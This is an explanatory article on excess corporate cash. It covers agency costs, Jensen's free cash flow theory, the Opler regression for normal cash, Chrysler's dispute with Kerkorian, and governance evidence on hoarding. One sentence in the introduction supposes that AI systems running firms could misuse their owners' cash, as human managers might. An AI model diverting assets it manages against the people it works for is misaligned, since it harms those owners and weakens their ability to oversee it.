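# Excess corporate cash and what shareholders think a retained dollar is worth

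## Why companies keep cash and why owners worry about it

A company's cash holdings are its bank deposits plus marketable securities, such as Treasury bills, that it can sell quickly. Every company needs some cash to pay wages and suppliers, but many keep far more than that. In *The Marginal Value of Cash*, a review of the theory, Bolton, Chen and Wang (2024) report that the median listed US company outside finance held 5.4% of its total assets in cash in 1970 and 16.4% in 2022. At the 75th percentile, the share rose from 10% to 48.8% over the same period.

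A company can return excess cash to its shareholders by paying dividends or buying back its own shares, both of which economists call payout. Managers control whatever the company does not pay out. They are agents, meaning that they act on behalf of someone else (the principal), here the shareholders, but they also have aims of their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) introduced the term agency cost for what owners lose because managers pursue those aims, plus what owners spend on supervising them. Shareholders therefore have reason to ask whether a dollar left in the company is still worth a dollar to them. The question also arises for AI-run firms, in which AI systems make most management decisions, including how to use the cash, because those systems would also be agents in charge of other people's assets. If share prices fall when investors expect managers to misuse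 cash, the people such a firm is supposed to work for might be able to treat a low price as a warning.

### The one-dollar benchmark

The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that in an idealised market a firm's value does not depend on how it finances itself. Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* compares the firm to a pizza, whose size does not depend on the number of slices. In 1961 Modigliani and Miller extended the argument to dividends.

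Suppose a company has 100 shares, a business worth $900 and $100 in Treasury bills, so each share sells for $10. If the company pays out the $100, each share is worth $9 and its holder has a dollar in hand. If it keeps the $100, the share stays at $10, and a holder who wants the dollar can sell a tenth of a share. Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1999) point out in *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings* that a firm which borrows a dollar and puts it into liquid assets also leaves its shareholders as rich as before, so cash is negative debt.

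A dollar that a company keeps should be worth exactly a dollar to its shareholders if there are no taxes, raising money costs nothing, investors know what managers know, and managers act for the shareholders. No real company meets these conditions. Pagano (2005) argues in *The Modigliani-Miller Theorems* that the result is still useful, because knowing when financial policy does not matter helps economists see when it does. If a kept dollar is worth more or less than a dollar, at least one condition must have failed. Some failures raise its value and others lower it, however, and the share price reflects only their combined effect.

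### Costly finance, bad years and taxes

Keynes described the transaction motive for holding cash in the 1930s. Selling shares or bonds costs a fixed sum for bankers and lawyers, plus a percentage of the amount raised. Because of the fixed sum, it makes sense for a firm to raise money rarely and in large amounts, and to spend from a cash balance in between. Holding that balance also has a cost, because assets that are easy to sell pay a lower return. According to Opler and colleagues, a firm that serves its shareholders adds cash until the return lost on the last dollar equals the amount that dollar takes off the expected cost of running short. Large firms need proportionally less cash because the fixed cost of raising money does not grow with their size.

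The precautionary motive for holding cash is to avoid losing worthwhile projects in bad years. *Corporate Liquidity Management* (Almeida, Campello and colleagues, 2013) is a survey built around a model of this motive. In an invented example, a plant needs another $80 million after a bad year and would then bring in $140 million. Managers will do the work well only if they keep a good part of the proceeds, so the firm can promise outsiders no more than $60 million. Outsiders therefore won't put up the full $80 million, even though finishing the plant is worthwhile. The firm loses the plant unless it already has the missing $20 million.

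Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf showed in 1984 that a company may also pass up a good project because its managers know more about its value than the people who buy its new shares. Suppose investors think a company's existing business is equally likely to be worth $100 million or $200 million, but its managers know it is worth $200 million. A new project costs $100 million and will bring in $110 million. If the company sells shares at a price that reflects the average, the buyers get about 38% of a company that is really worth $310 million. The old shareholders keep about $191 million, which is less than the $200 million they have without the project, so managers acting in their interest would turn it down. If the company already had $100 million in cash, the managers would go ahead, and the old shareholders would keep the full $10 million gain.

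Bolton and colleagues put the general point in one line. A firm has cash *w*, invests *I* and earns *f(I)*, with diminishing returns. Whatever it lacks it raises outside, at an extra cost *C(I − w)*. If it raises anything at all, its best investment satisfies

f′(I) = 1 + C′(I − w),

and the right-hand side is also the value of one more dollar of cash, since that dollar replaces an outside dollar and saves the cost of raising it. A firm that can pay for every good project itself saves nothing, and its extra dollar is worth exactly one. In their numerical illustration the first outside dollar costs nine cents extra. With those figures a firm that starts with no cash invests about a quarter less than it should, and another dollar would be worth about $1.10 to it.

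Taxes mostly lower the value of a retained dollar. The government taxes the interest on a firm's Treasury bills as corporate income, then taxes shareholders when the income reaches them. At a corporate rate of 21%, a dollar that stays in Treasury bills for ever is worth only 79 cents to a tax-exempt shareholder, even if nobody misuses any of it. Taxes on payouts also lower the benchmark for a spare dollar inside the firm, from a dollar to a dollar minus the tax shareholders would owe on receiving it.

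Tax can also lead companies to accumulate cash. Almeida and colleagues describe how Apple issued $17 billion of bonds in April 2013, then the largest corporate offering in history, to help return money to shareholders while it held a large amount of cash abroad. Apple would have owed US tax if it had brought that cash home. Researchers disagree about how much of the general rise in cash tax explains. Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson found that repatriation tax could not explain the increase at US multinationals, and linked the increase to the intensity of their research spending.

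### Jensen's free cash flow argument

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, considers a case that these motives leave out, in which managers want something shareholders do not.

1. Managers gain when their firm grows, even past the size that is best for its owners. Growth puts more resources under their control, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms that reward middle managers by promotion also need new posts to promote them into.
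2. Some firms generate free cash flow, which Jensen defines as cash flow beyond what it takes to fund every project with a positive net present value, meaning every project that earns more than investors could get elsewhere at the same risk.
3. Managers of such firms would rather keep the money than pay it out. A payout shrinks what they control and makes it likelier that they will have to ask the capital markets for funds, and so submit to scrutiny.
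4. Competition does little to stop them. It punishes waste where margins are thin, but free cash flow comes from activities with fat margins. That leaves the firm's internal controls and the threat of a takeover.

If all four conditions hold, managers put the money into projects that earn too little, or into inefficiency, and a retained dollar is worth less than a dollar. Jensen's remedy was debt, because a firm can cut a promised dividend, but lenders who don't receive their interest can take the firm to bankruptcy court.

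Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s the industry had high profits and too much capacity. It kept exploring, but estimates of the value it found ranged from less than 60 to 90 cents for each dollar it spent. Exxon bought a maker of office equipment, and Mobil bought a retailer. Jensen also cites John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, who found that oil companies' share prices fell when they announced more exploration, while other industrial firms' prices rose when they announced more investment. That finding is better evidence than the failed acquisitions, which Jensen attributes partly to bad luck. Still, the example covers one industry after one extraordinary price shock, and Jensen chose it because it fitted his argument.

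Managers who keep free cash flow in Treasury bills cost their shareholders some tax and little else. Shareholders lose much more only if managers spend the money badly, now or later. Investors who discount a retained dollar by more than that tax must therefore expect such spending.

The other objection comes from the precautionary motive. Cash that looks idle this year may pay for next year's best project, and a firm that has paid it all out may have to give up that project, like the company in the share-sale example. Jensen accepted part of this objection and exempted fast-growing firms with profitable projects and no free cash flow. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz, 2025) restates the theory with the same limit. The danger depends on how much cash the existing business generates and how few good uses the firm has for it. But managers draw up the list of good projects, and outsiders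 cannot see it. Managers will say the cash has a purpose whether they want a bigger firm or are preparing for a recession.

In the 1990s the investor Kirk Kerkorian pressed Chrysler to give up part of a cash reserve of almost $8 billion, and in 1995 he tried to take control of the company. In February 1996 the two sides signed a five-year truce, under which Chrysler agreed to return any liquid assets above $7.5 billion to its shareholders.

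### Why cash is easier to misuse than a factory

A company that wants to swap a tyre factory for a chain of hotels must first sell the factory, usually in public and often at a loss. But managers can draw on cash with little scrutiny and have wide discretion over its use, so Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2004), in *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings*, chose cash as the asset in which to look for the effects of weak supervision. They also extended Jensen's argument from the yearly flow of spare money to the stock a firm has already built up, specifically to excess cash, meaning the part beyond what its operations and investments require.

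*The Paradox of Liquidity* (Myers and Rajan, 1998) gives a theoretical reason for owners to worry about cash. Cash is good insurance because it is liquid, but its liquidity also makes it easy to divert. The more easily a firm can convert its assets, the less able it is to commit itself to a course of action. In some circumstances, greater liquidity therefore reduces the amount outsiders will provide, even though a lender can sell liquid assets quickly.

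For managers, cash and debt do not simply cancel out. Opler and colleagues note that managers can spend cash whenever they like but may not be able to borrow whenever they like. A company with $5 billion in cash and $5 billion of debt therefore gives its managers more freedom than one with neither. But a large cash balance also attracts bidders, who can use the target's own cash to help pay for the takeover.

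### How researchers measure governance

In Jensen's argument, managers waste money only when nobody stops them, so testing it requires a measure of corporate governance. Corporate governance means the rules, owners and outside pressures that let shareholders discipline managers. Researchers cannot observe its strength directly, so they rely on a few indirect measures.

The most common measure of corporate governance is a count of antitakeover provisions, the charter terms and laws that make it harder to buy a firm and replace its managers. One example is the poison pill, which lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once a hostile bidder's stake passes a set level. *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2003) scored about 1,500 large US firms on 24 such provisions. An investor who bought the tenth of firms with the strongest shareholder rights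 and sold the tenth with the weakest would have earned an abnormal return of 8.5% a year in the 1990s. In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell cut the list to the six provisions they thought mattered most. The two scores have a correlation of 0.74.

Later work has cast doubt on these counts of takeover defences. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang found that their link with stock returns disappeared in 2000–2008. The raw scores also fail to track takeovers. In *Do Takeover Defense Indices Measure Takeover Deterrence?*, Karpoff, Schonlau and Wehrly (2017) found that higher scores went with fewer acquisitions only after a statistical correction for the fact that firms choose their own defences, often because they expect a bid. Karpoff, Schonlau and Wehrly (2022) could tie at most 11 of the 24 provisions to fewer takeovers. Baker (2023) reran the standard tests of state anti-takeover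 laws with current methods and found little evidence that the laws changed what firms did. Lawyers had long expected this, since a board without a poison pill can adopt one whenever a bidder appears. A count of provisions is therefore a noisy measure that partly reflects the firm's own view of its situation.

Another stand-in is the presence of blockholders, investors with stakes above 5%. A shareholder with a thousandth of the company bears the full cost of monitoring its managers but gets only a thousandth of the benefit, while a blockholder gets enough to make the effort worthwhile. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith add up all the institutional stakes above 5% in each firm and, as an alternative, the holdings of public pension funds, which often monitor more actively. They compare the top third of firms with the bottom third and drop the middle, partly because it is unclear how much better a 7%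 block is than a 6% one. The sum measures investors' ability to supervise managers rather than whether they do so, because a fund that never votes against management adds as much to it as an activist with the same stake.

Insiders' voting rights matter most in dual-class firms, where insiders hold shares with extra votes. An insider with 60% of the votes and 15% of the shares bears 15 cents of every wasted dollar, and the other shareholders cannot remove them. The gap between votes and ownership measures unchecked control more directly than a count of charter provisions does. Most studies that use these counts leave out dual-class firms because the original index did, according to *Governance Measures*, an academic wiki page. Share ownership alone is harder to interpret. Opler and colleagues point out that a manager with a large stake shares the owners' losses but is also safer from outside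 pressure, and may hoard cash out of caution because so much of the manager's own wealth depends on the firm.

To compare countries, researchers score how well national law protects shareholders. A firm has little influence over its country's law, so this measure largely avoids the problem of firms choosing their own score. But it gives every firm in a country the same score, however well its own board behaves. Countries with weak shareholder law may also differ in their banks, taxes and capital markets, which affect the value of cash for reasons unrelated to managers.

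## How normal and excess cash are measured

Kirk Kerkorian thought Chrysler held too much cash and its board disagreed, but neither side had an accepted standard to appeal to. Researchers who compare thousands of firms usually set a standard by fitting a statistical model that predicts a firm's cash from its size, debt, risk and other characteristics. The prediction is the firm's normal cash, and anything above it is excess cash. The calculation makes most sense if firms aim for a particular level of cash, but economists have disputed whether they do.

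### Do firms aim for a level of cash?

In the trade-off model, a firm adds cash until the return it loses on the last dollar equals that dollar's benefit, which is a smaller chance of running short. Opler and colleagues define running short as having to cut investment or dividends, or to raise money by selling securities or assets. The lost return is about the same for every dollar, but the benefit shrinks as cash grows, because the first few million dollars cover likely shortages and later millions cover rare ones.

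Suppose each $10 million of cash costs a firm $200,000 a year in lost return. The first $10 million saves it $900,000 a year in expected shortage costs, the second $500,000, the third $300,000 and the fourth $150,000. The firm should hold $30 million, because the fourth $10 million would save less than it costs. If the firm's sales become more erratic and all of those savings double, the fourth $10 million saves $300,000 and is worth holding too. The model therefore predicts that firms hold more cash when they are riskier or have better projects to lose, and less when they can raise money cheaply.

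The rival theory is the financing hierarchy, also called the pecking order. To avoid selling shares too cheaply, as in Myers and Majluf's example, firms spend their own money first and borrow when it runs out. In good years they repay debt as it falls due and let the remaining cash build up, and in bad years they draw it down. Nobody chooses the level of cash, which follows profits, and shareholders have no reason to object as long as holding it costs them nothing. That condition is hard to meet, and if cash costs anything to hold, a firm that lets it build up will eventually have too much.

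The two theories share many predictions but differ on a few. The hierarchy predicts that large firms hold more cash relative to their assets because they have presumably been successful, while the trade-off model predicts that they hold less because of economies of scale. The hierarchy also predicts that heavy investment drains cash, while in the trade-off model it is a reason to hold more.

To test whether cash returns to a target level, Opler and colleagues regressed each year's change in the cash ratio on the previous year's change for each of 10,441 firms. The median coefficient was −0.24, so if a firm's ratio rose by four percentage points one year, it tended to fall by about one point the next. This is weak evidence for a target, because the method exaggerates such reversals in short series and cash that followed fluctuating profits could reverse in the same way.

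Opler and colleagues ran a better test of whether firms steer towards a cash target or let profits determine their cash, using 1,048 firms with complete data from 1971 to 1994. Each year, firms closed between 21% and 33% of the gap between their cash and an estimated target, depending on the estimation method. The researchers also computed each firm's deficit, meaning its dividends, investment, additions to working capital and debt falling due, minus the cash from its operations. Each dollar of deficit reduced a firm's cash by about 22 cents. The target explained 8% to 14% of the variation in yearly changes in cash, the deficit explained 13%, and the two together explained 21% to 27%. Because the combined share is nearly the sum of the separate shares, firms seem to steer towards a target while also letting profits move their cash away from it.

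Cash holdings responded more to a surplus or deficit at firms above their target than at firms below it. With a target based on size and industry risk, each dollar of surplus or deficit moved cash by 36 cents at firms above the target and 12 cents at firms below it. With a more detailed target, the figures were 24 and 17 cents. Firms that already had plenty of cash kept more of the money from a good year, which is consistent with Jensen's argument. But all 1,048 firms had survived for 24 years, and such firms have had more good years than most.

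### The regression, variable by variable

Opler and colleagues then estimated how much cash a firm with given characteristics holds. Their main sample has 87,117 firm-years (one firm observed in one year) of listed US companies from 1971 to 1994, excluding financial firms and utilities. The median firm had assets of $90 million and $6 million in cash. The researchers divided cash and marketable securities by net assets, meaning total assets minus those holdings, and took the natural logarithm of the ratio. They ran a separate regression for each of the 24 years and averaged the coefficients, a procedure known as Fama-MacBeth.

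Because the model works in logarithms, each characteristic raises or lowers normal cash by a percentage. The coefficients give the following effects.

- **Debt** has the largest effect. A firm at the 75th percentile, with debt equal to 38% of its assets, has less than half the normal cash of one at the 25th percentile, with 10%. The hierarchy offers an easy explanation, since profitable firms pay off debt and accumulate cash at the same time.
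- **Net working capital** is mostly inventories and customers' unpaid bills, minus what the firm owes in the short term. A firm can turn much of it into cash, so it is a substitute. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers normal cash by about 26%.
- **The market-to-book ratio** compares the market value of a firm with the accounting value of its assets. A high ratio is a common sign of growth opportunities that a cash shortage would endanger. The same move between percentiles raises normal cash by about 12%.
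- **Research spending** is hard for outsiders to judge, which makes outside money expensive. Most firms in the sample reported none. A firm that spends 20% of its sales on research has about 29% more normal cash than one that spends nothing.
- **Size** lowers normal cash, but only slightly. A firm with a hundred times the assets of another holds about 18% less in proportion.
- **Industry risk** is the volatility of cash flow in the firm's industry over 20 years, and **cash flow** is the firm's own earnings after interest, taxes and dividends. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of either raises normal cash by only 5% or 6%.
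- **Dividends** give a firm something to cut when money is short, and payers have about 10% less normal cash. Firms in **regulated industries**, such as railroads and airlines before deregulation, have about 13% less.
- **Capital spending** makes no measurable difference. Its coefficient is 0.07 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The effects of size and research spending fit the trade-off model better than the hierarchy model. The two models also predict different effects for capital spending, but the results don't favor either one. The coefficient on capital spending is clearly positive, at 0.49, in a regression that pools all the years. In a comparison of long-run averages across the 1,048 surviving firms, it is −2.2, meaning that firms that invested more held less cash.

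The characteristics together explain about 22% of the variation in log cash ratios. Allowing each industry its own average raises the share only to 23%.

### Normal cash for an invented firm

A hypothetical manufacturer has $1 billion of total assets in 1994 dollars, including $150 million in cash, which leaves $850 million of net assets. Its debt is a quarter of its total assets, and its other characteristics are in the table. The model measures size as the logarithm of total assets in millions of dollars.

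| Characteristic | Firm's value | Coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −2.017 |
| Market-to-book ratio | 1.5 | 0.1515 | 0.227 |
| Size, ln(1,000) | 6.908 | −0.0439 | −0.303 |
| Cash flow / net assets | 0.08 | 0.6601 | 0.053 |
| Net working capital / net assets | 0.15 | −0.9713 | −0.146 |
| Capital spending / net assets | 0.07 | 0.0703 | 0.005 |
| Debt / total assets | 0.25 | −2.8145 | −0.704 |
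| Industry risk | 0.10 | 0.4533 | 0.045 |
| Research / sales | 0.03 | 1.2783 | 0.038 |
| Pays a dividend (1 = yes) | 1 | −0.1001 | −0.100 |
| Regulated industry (1 = yes) | 0 | −0.1438 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | **−2.90** |

1. The sum is the predicted logarithm of the cash ratio, −2.90.
2. Raising *e* to that power gives the ratio itself, 0.055. The firm's normal cash is 5.5% of its net assets.
3. Multiplying by $850 million gives normal cash of about $47 million.
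4. The firm holds $150 million, so its excess cash is about $103 million.

More than two-thirds of the firm's cash is therefore excess, but a residual of this size does not make the firm unusual, because the model leaves 78% of the variation unexplained and its typical error is large. If log cash ratios follow a bell curve, the sample's quartiles imply that about two-thirds of firms just like this one hold between $13 million and $166 million, and about one in six hold at least as much as this firm does.

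Estimates of normal cash also depend on which variables the model includes. A firm decides its debt, dividends and investment along with its cash, so Opler and colleagues also estimated the model without those three variables. This makes little difference for the firm in the table, whose normal cash falls from $47 million to $45 million. If the firm had no debt but was otherwise the same, the full model would put its normal cash at $94 million and the shorter one still at $45 million, so its excess cash would be either $56 million or $105 million. Neither model is obviously the right one. The shorter one explains only about 10% of the variation, but the full one can classify cash as normal because of management's other financial decisions.

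### Chrysler's $7.5 billion

Chrysler held $5.1 billion in cash in 1994, and over $3.9 billion of it was excess under Opler and colleagues' model. Its normal cash was therefore no more than about $1.2 billion, less than 3% of its net assets.

The $5.1 billion seems to leave out Chrysler's marketable securities, which the researchers' definition of cash includes. Chrysler's *Form 10-Q* (1995), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists $5,145 million of cash and $3,226 million of marketable securities at the end of 1994. With the securities, Chrysler held $8.4 billion, and its excess cash was about $7 billion. The same balance sheet covers Chrysler's lending business, with $12.4 billion of finance receivables and related items. Much of the group's $13 billion of debt presumably paid for car loans. Because debt lowers normal cash in the model, including the lending business makes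 the car company appear to need less cash.

Kerkorian, who then owned 9% of Chrysler, wrote to its board in November 1994 to ask for a share buyback, a stock split and a higher dividend. Within three weeks the board had raised the dividend by 60% and approved a $1 billion buyback. It also announced that it would set aside $7.5 billion in cash by the end of the year. In the Los Angeles Times' *Chrysler Moves to Reward Investors, Including No. 1* (1994), an analyst said that Chrysler would probably have made the payments anyway and that Kerkorian had sped them up.

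In April 1995 Kerkorian offered $55 a share for the rest of Chrysler, about 40% above the market price, and planned to use $5.5 billion of Chrysler's own cash to help pay for it. The *Preliminary Proxy Statement* (1995) filed by his investment company, Tracinda, reprints the letters that followed. Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton, wrote that car sales are cyclical and that the company planned to spend $23 billion on new products over five years. Kerkorian replied that Eaton had not explained how Chrysler chose its $7.5 billion cash target: "Why not $5 billion? Why not $10 billion?"

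It was a fair question, and the regression does not answer it well either. Kerkorian's letter estimated that Chrysler used $4 billion of cash over three years in the downturn around the Gulf War, and the buyout plan would have left the company with more than $4 billion. So even an investor trying to get cash out of Chrysler planned to leave it with over three times the normal level estimated by the model. The regression includes industry risk, but the coefficient is so small that the estimate of normal cash is only slightly higher for a cyclical business than for a steady one.

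By the truce in February 1996, Kerkorian's stake had grown to about 14%, and the Roanoke Times' *Chrysler Battle Ends* (1996) reported that he had promised not to buy more for five years. Chrysler doubled its 1996 buyback to $2 billion and added $1 billion for 1997. According to Chrysler's *Standstill and Settlement Agreements* (1996), however, the board only "reaffirmed" an existing policy of paying out cash that exceeded its target and was not needed for the car business, and it would keep reviewing the target. Kerkorian got faster payouts, but the board still set the cash target itself, and the $7.5 billion was about six times the model's estimate of normal cash.

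### Why cash ratios doubled after 1980

Researchers can also use a model fitted to one period to test whether firms later held more cash than their characteristics would predict. Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2006), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash*, applied the Opler regression to US industrial firms from 1980 to 2004, when the average ratio of cash to total assets rose from 10.5% to 24%. By 2004 the average firm could have paid off all its debt with its cash. A later version, with data to 2006, also found that the ratio had more than doubled.

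The rise in cash ratios was surprising because better forecasting and new ways to insure against risk should have let firms hold less cash. Average ratios rose in every size group, most sharply among smaller firms. The average more than doubled among firms that did not pay dividends but showed no upward trend among those that did.

To explain the rise in cash, Bates and colleagues fitted the model to the 1980s and used it to predict cash in later years. In 2001–2004 firms on average held no more than the model predicted, so changes in their characteristics could account for the rise. Cash flows had become riskier, partly because many young firms had gone public. Firms held more cash in place of inventories and unpaid customer bills, and they spent more on research and less on buildings and equipment. Bates and colleagues concluded that the precautionary motive had played an important part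 in the rise and that agency problems did not explain it.

The model is often wrong about individual firms, but it can still get the average right because its errors largely cancel out. It was less accurate for some groups, overstating the cash of dividend payers by about 3% of assets and understating that of firms within five years of going public by 8%.

Estimates of excess cash also depend on which years count as normal. In *Is there a U.S. high cash holdings puzzle after the financial crisis?*, Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson (2013) used firms from 45 countries and took the late 1990s as their base. They found that US firms held abnormal cash worth 1.0% of their assets in 2004–2006 and 1.93% in 2009–2010, while foreign firms held almost none. Bates and colleagues had found no abnormal cash in 2001–2004 using a model estimated on data from the 1980s. The two samples also differ, so the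 base period may not account for the whole difference.

The year 1980 is a convenient starting point. *The Evolution of Corporate Cash* (Graham and Leary, 2017) uses nearly a century of data and finds that cash holdings more than doubled in the first 25 years, then fell back to their 1920 level by 1970, so a researcher who started in the 1940s would have had to explain a decline.

Averages can also hide who holds the cash. Pinkowitz and colleagues estimated that private companies' cash fell from 4% to 3% of assets between 1990 and 2010, while listed companies' cash rose from 5% to almost 12%. A few listed companies held much of the cash. In 2010, five technology companies held about $201 billion between them, led by Apple with $51 billion and Microsoft with $46 billion. These figures may be too low, because the usual measure leaves out securities that a company classes as long-term investments.

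By 2018, US nonfinancial companies held close to $4 trillion in cash and marketable securities. Bolton and colleagues report median cash holdings for 2022 about two percentage points above the peak of 14.3% of assets that Pinkowitz and colleagues found after the financial crisis, though the two samples differ.

### Foreign taxes and cash held abroad

For decades the United States taxed the profits of its companies' foreign subsidiaries only when the parent received the money, so Apple and others could put off the tax by leaving cash in those subsidiaries. A subsidiary could even keep the cash in a New York bank.

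*Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash* (Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen, 2018) measures domestic and foreign cash separately. It uses a confidential government survey, compulsory for US multinationals, that records the cash in each foreign subsidiary, and subtracts the total from the cash in each company's public accounts to get its domestic cash. Most of the rise in cash was in the foreign subsidiaries. The usual precautionary variables explained domestic cash but not foreign cash, which grew as foreign tax rates fell and as rules against moving profits between countries were loosened. Companies with patents and other intellectual property had accumulated the most abroad, because such property is easy to assign to a subsidiary in a low-tax country.

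Other researchers who looked at companies' total cash doubted that tax was the main cause. Bates and colleagues found that firms without foreign taxable income increased their cash more than firms with it. *Multinationals and the High Cash Holdings Puzzle* (Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson 2012), an earlier version of their 2013 paper, did find that after the financial crisis US multinationals held more cash than comparable domestic firms, by over 3% of assets. But it also found that multinationals' cash did not fall after Congress passed a tax break in 2004 to encourage companies to bring money home, and that firms did not increase their cash when they became multinational. Multinationals that did no research did not increase their cash relative to domestic firms that did none.

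Both sides found that research-intensive companies held the most cash. Pinkowitz and colleagues found that such companies held a lot of cash even before they expanded abroad, while Faulkender and colleagues argued that research gave companies the means to shift profits. The survey is better evidence of where firms held their cash, and the comparisons of total cash are better evidence of how much they would have held anyway. Pinkowitz and colleagues themselves suggested that the tax on repatriated profits might affect where firms hold cash more than how much they hold. Tax probably explains much of the cash in multinationals' foreign subsidiaries, but it cannot explain the rise in cash since 1980 among firms with no foreign profits. Congress largely removed the reason to delay repatriation when it changed the tax law at the end of 2017.

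The Opler regression has no variable for foreign taxes. A multinational that kept profits abroad only to defer tax therefore appears to hold excess cash, even if its managers served shareholders well.

### What excess cash contains

Excess cash is a residual, so it includes the effect of everything the model leaves out. When Opler and colleagues added credit ratings to their model for 1994, they found that firms with an investment-grade rating held about 40% less cash than otherwise similar firms. Their main model omits ratings, so it understates an unrated firm's normal cash and therefore overstates its excess cash. They also had no data on credit lines, which reduce a firm's need for cash by letting it borrow from a bank when necessary.

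Normal cash is an average, which may not be the right amount for a firm to hold. The residuals in each year's regression must average zero, so if every firm in the country doubled its cash for no good reason, the higher level would count as normal. Estimating normal cash from a fixed base period would reveal the change, but would require assuming that firms held the right amount in those years. Pinkowitz and colleagues would have preferred a benchmark from theory, but wrote that no good theoretical model exists for this purpose.

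Using the market-to-book ratio to estimate normal cash creates a further difficulty, because the ratio depends on the share price. If investors expect managers to waste money, the share price and the ratio fall, which lowers the estimate of normal cash. Part of the firm's measured excess cash may then result from its low share price, which is a problem for studies that use excess cash to explain share prices.

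The model also works poorly for a firm that is saving for a planned investment. Suppose the invented manufacturer decides to build a $300 million data center in two years' time and puts aside $100 million a year. After two years it holds $350 million. The model includes this year's capital spending, with a coefficient close to zero, but not next year's. Normal cash rises by only about $7 million, mostly because debt is now a smaller share of total assets. Excess cash almost triples, to nearly $300 million, even though the firm is about to spend that much on the data center. A year later it has spent the money and most of the excess is gone.

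Opler and colleagues tried to account for firms that have just raised money they will soon spend by adding the next year's change in cash to the regression, since these firms' cash is about to fall. The share of variation explained rose from 22% to 33%. Part of this gain may be mechanical, because cash that is high by chance tends to fall afterward. The adjustment also reaches only one year ahead, which is too short for a project that takes five years to pay for. It also adjusts for money that a firm is about to waste on a bad takeover, so it can remove from excess cash some of the misuse that researchers are looking for.

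How long the excess lasts gives some indication of its cause. Among firms that entered the top quarter of excess cash for the first time, 44% had left it a year later, but 39% were in it five years later. An excess that disappears within a year may have been money on its way to a project, or it may have gone on covering losses. One that lasts for five years is harder to attribute to timing, but it could still reflect the lack of a credit line, profits left abroad or a board that fears the next recession as much as Chrysler's did. To treat it as a sign of bad management, researchers also need to know who supervises the managers and how the managers use the money.

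## Whether weakly governed firms hoard cash or spend it

People who distrust badly supervised managers complain that they keep too much cash and that they waste what they keep. Writers often treat these as one complaint, although hoarding leaves a firm with a lot of cash and wasteful spending leaves it with little. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million a year that they have no good use for. After three years, Company A has $300 million in Treasury bills. Company B has spent $280 million on a restaurant chain that it does not know how to run, and has $20 million left. A model that estimates normal cash holdings would probably show a large excess at Company A and none at Company B. Yet Company A's shareholders have lost only some money to tax, while Company B's may have lost most of the money.

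Managers have reasons both to hoard cash and to spend it. Opler and colleagues point out that cash makes a firm safer and gives its managers more freedom, so managers are likely to put more weight on the precautionary motive than shareholders would. Jensen expected managers to spend the cash, because spending makes the firm bigger. To find out which is more common, researchers have studied how much cash firms hold and what becomes of it.

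### Cash levels outside the United States

Most of the evidence for hoarding comes from comparisons between countries. *International Corporate Governance and Corporate Cash Holdings* (Dittmar, Mahrt-Smith and Servaes, 2003) covered more than 11,000 firms in 45 countries and found that firms held up to twice as much cash where shareholders had weak rights as where they had strong ones. The effect of shareholder rights became stronger when the researchers controlled for differences in capital markets, which might also have explained the gap. According to Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith, a similar comparison by Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson in the same year found support for both the trade-off model and agency problems.

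Kalcheva and Lins (2003), in *International Evidence on Cash Holdings and Expected Managerial Agency Problems*, used data on both national law and managers' voting control in more than 5,000 firms from 31 countries. According to the literature review in Lie and Yang (2016), *Board Independence, Corporate Spending, and Cash Holdings*, the later published version of their paper also linked better shareholder protection with lower cash holdings.

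Countries differ in too many ways for any of these comparisons to settle the matter, so a change inside one country is better evidence. Lie and Yang describe a case from China, where the controlling shareholders of many listed companies once owned shares that they could not sell on the stock exchange. These owners gained little from a higher share price but did gain from access to the company's cash. Chen and colleagues (2012) found that the companies' cash holdings fell significantly when regulators allowed these shares to trade. This is what one would expect if the controlling owners had been hoarding cash, but the companies may also have needed smaller reserves because freely traded shares made it easier to raise money.

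Private companies should have low agency costs, because their owners often run them or keep a close eye on the people who do. Lie and Yang report Gao, Harford and Li's (2013) finding that public firms have higher agency costs than private firms and hold more cash as a result. Pinkowitz and colleagues estimate that public firms held almost four times as much cash as private firms in 2010. The precautionary motive alone would predict the reverse, because a private company cannot turn to the stock market in a bad year. But the public firms included Apple, Microsoft and many smaller companies that did a lot of research, and these might have held large reserves under any owner.

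### Cash levels within the United States

Studies comparing listed US companies mostly do not find that weakly governed firms hoard cash. Neither Opler and colleagues nor Bates and colleagues found that entrenched managers, whom shareholders cannot easily remove, hold more cash. Bates and colleagues measured entrenchment with the 24-provision index of takeover defences. Harford, Mansi and Maxwell (2008), in *Corporate governance and firm cash holdings in the US*, measured governance by takeover defences and insider share ownership, and found that weakly governed firms had smaller cash reserves than the others. They concluded that managers whom nobody controls spend cash quickly on acquisitions and capital projects.

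Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith, using data on 1,958 US firms from 1990 to 2003, estimate that weakly governed firms hold less cash than other firms in the same year, but that a firm holds more cash when its own governance is weaker. Firms with 7 takeover defences (the 25th percentile of the sample) hold about 7% more cash relative to sales than firms with 11 (the 75th percentile) in the same year. Yet a firm that cuts its defences from 11 to 7 ends up with about 8% less. The estimates for large shareholders follow the same pattern. When the combined stake of a firm's institutional blockholders rises from nothing to a fifth of the shares, its cash falls by about 8%. Firms with such blockholders hold about 4% more cash than other firms in the same year, though chance could explain that difference.

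Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith prefer to compare each firm with itself over time, because some firms, such as Microsoft, hold unusual amounts of cash for lasting reasons of their own. But takeover defences change slowly, and the index comes out only about every two years, so the comparison depends on few changes. Firms also choose when to change their defences, and a board that expects a bid may respond by both adding defences and building up cash.

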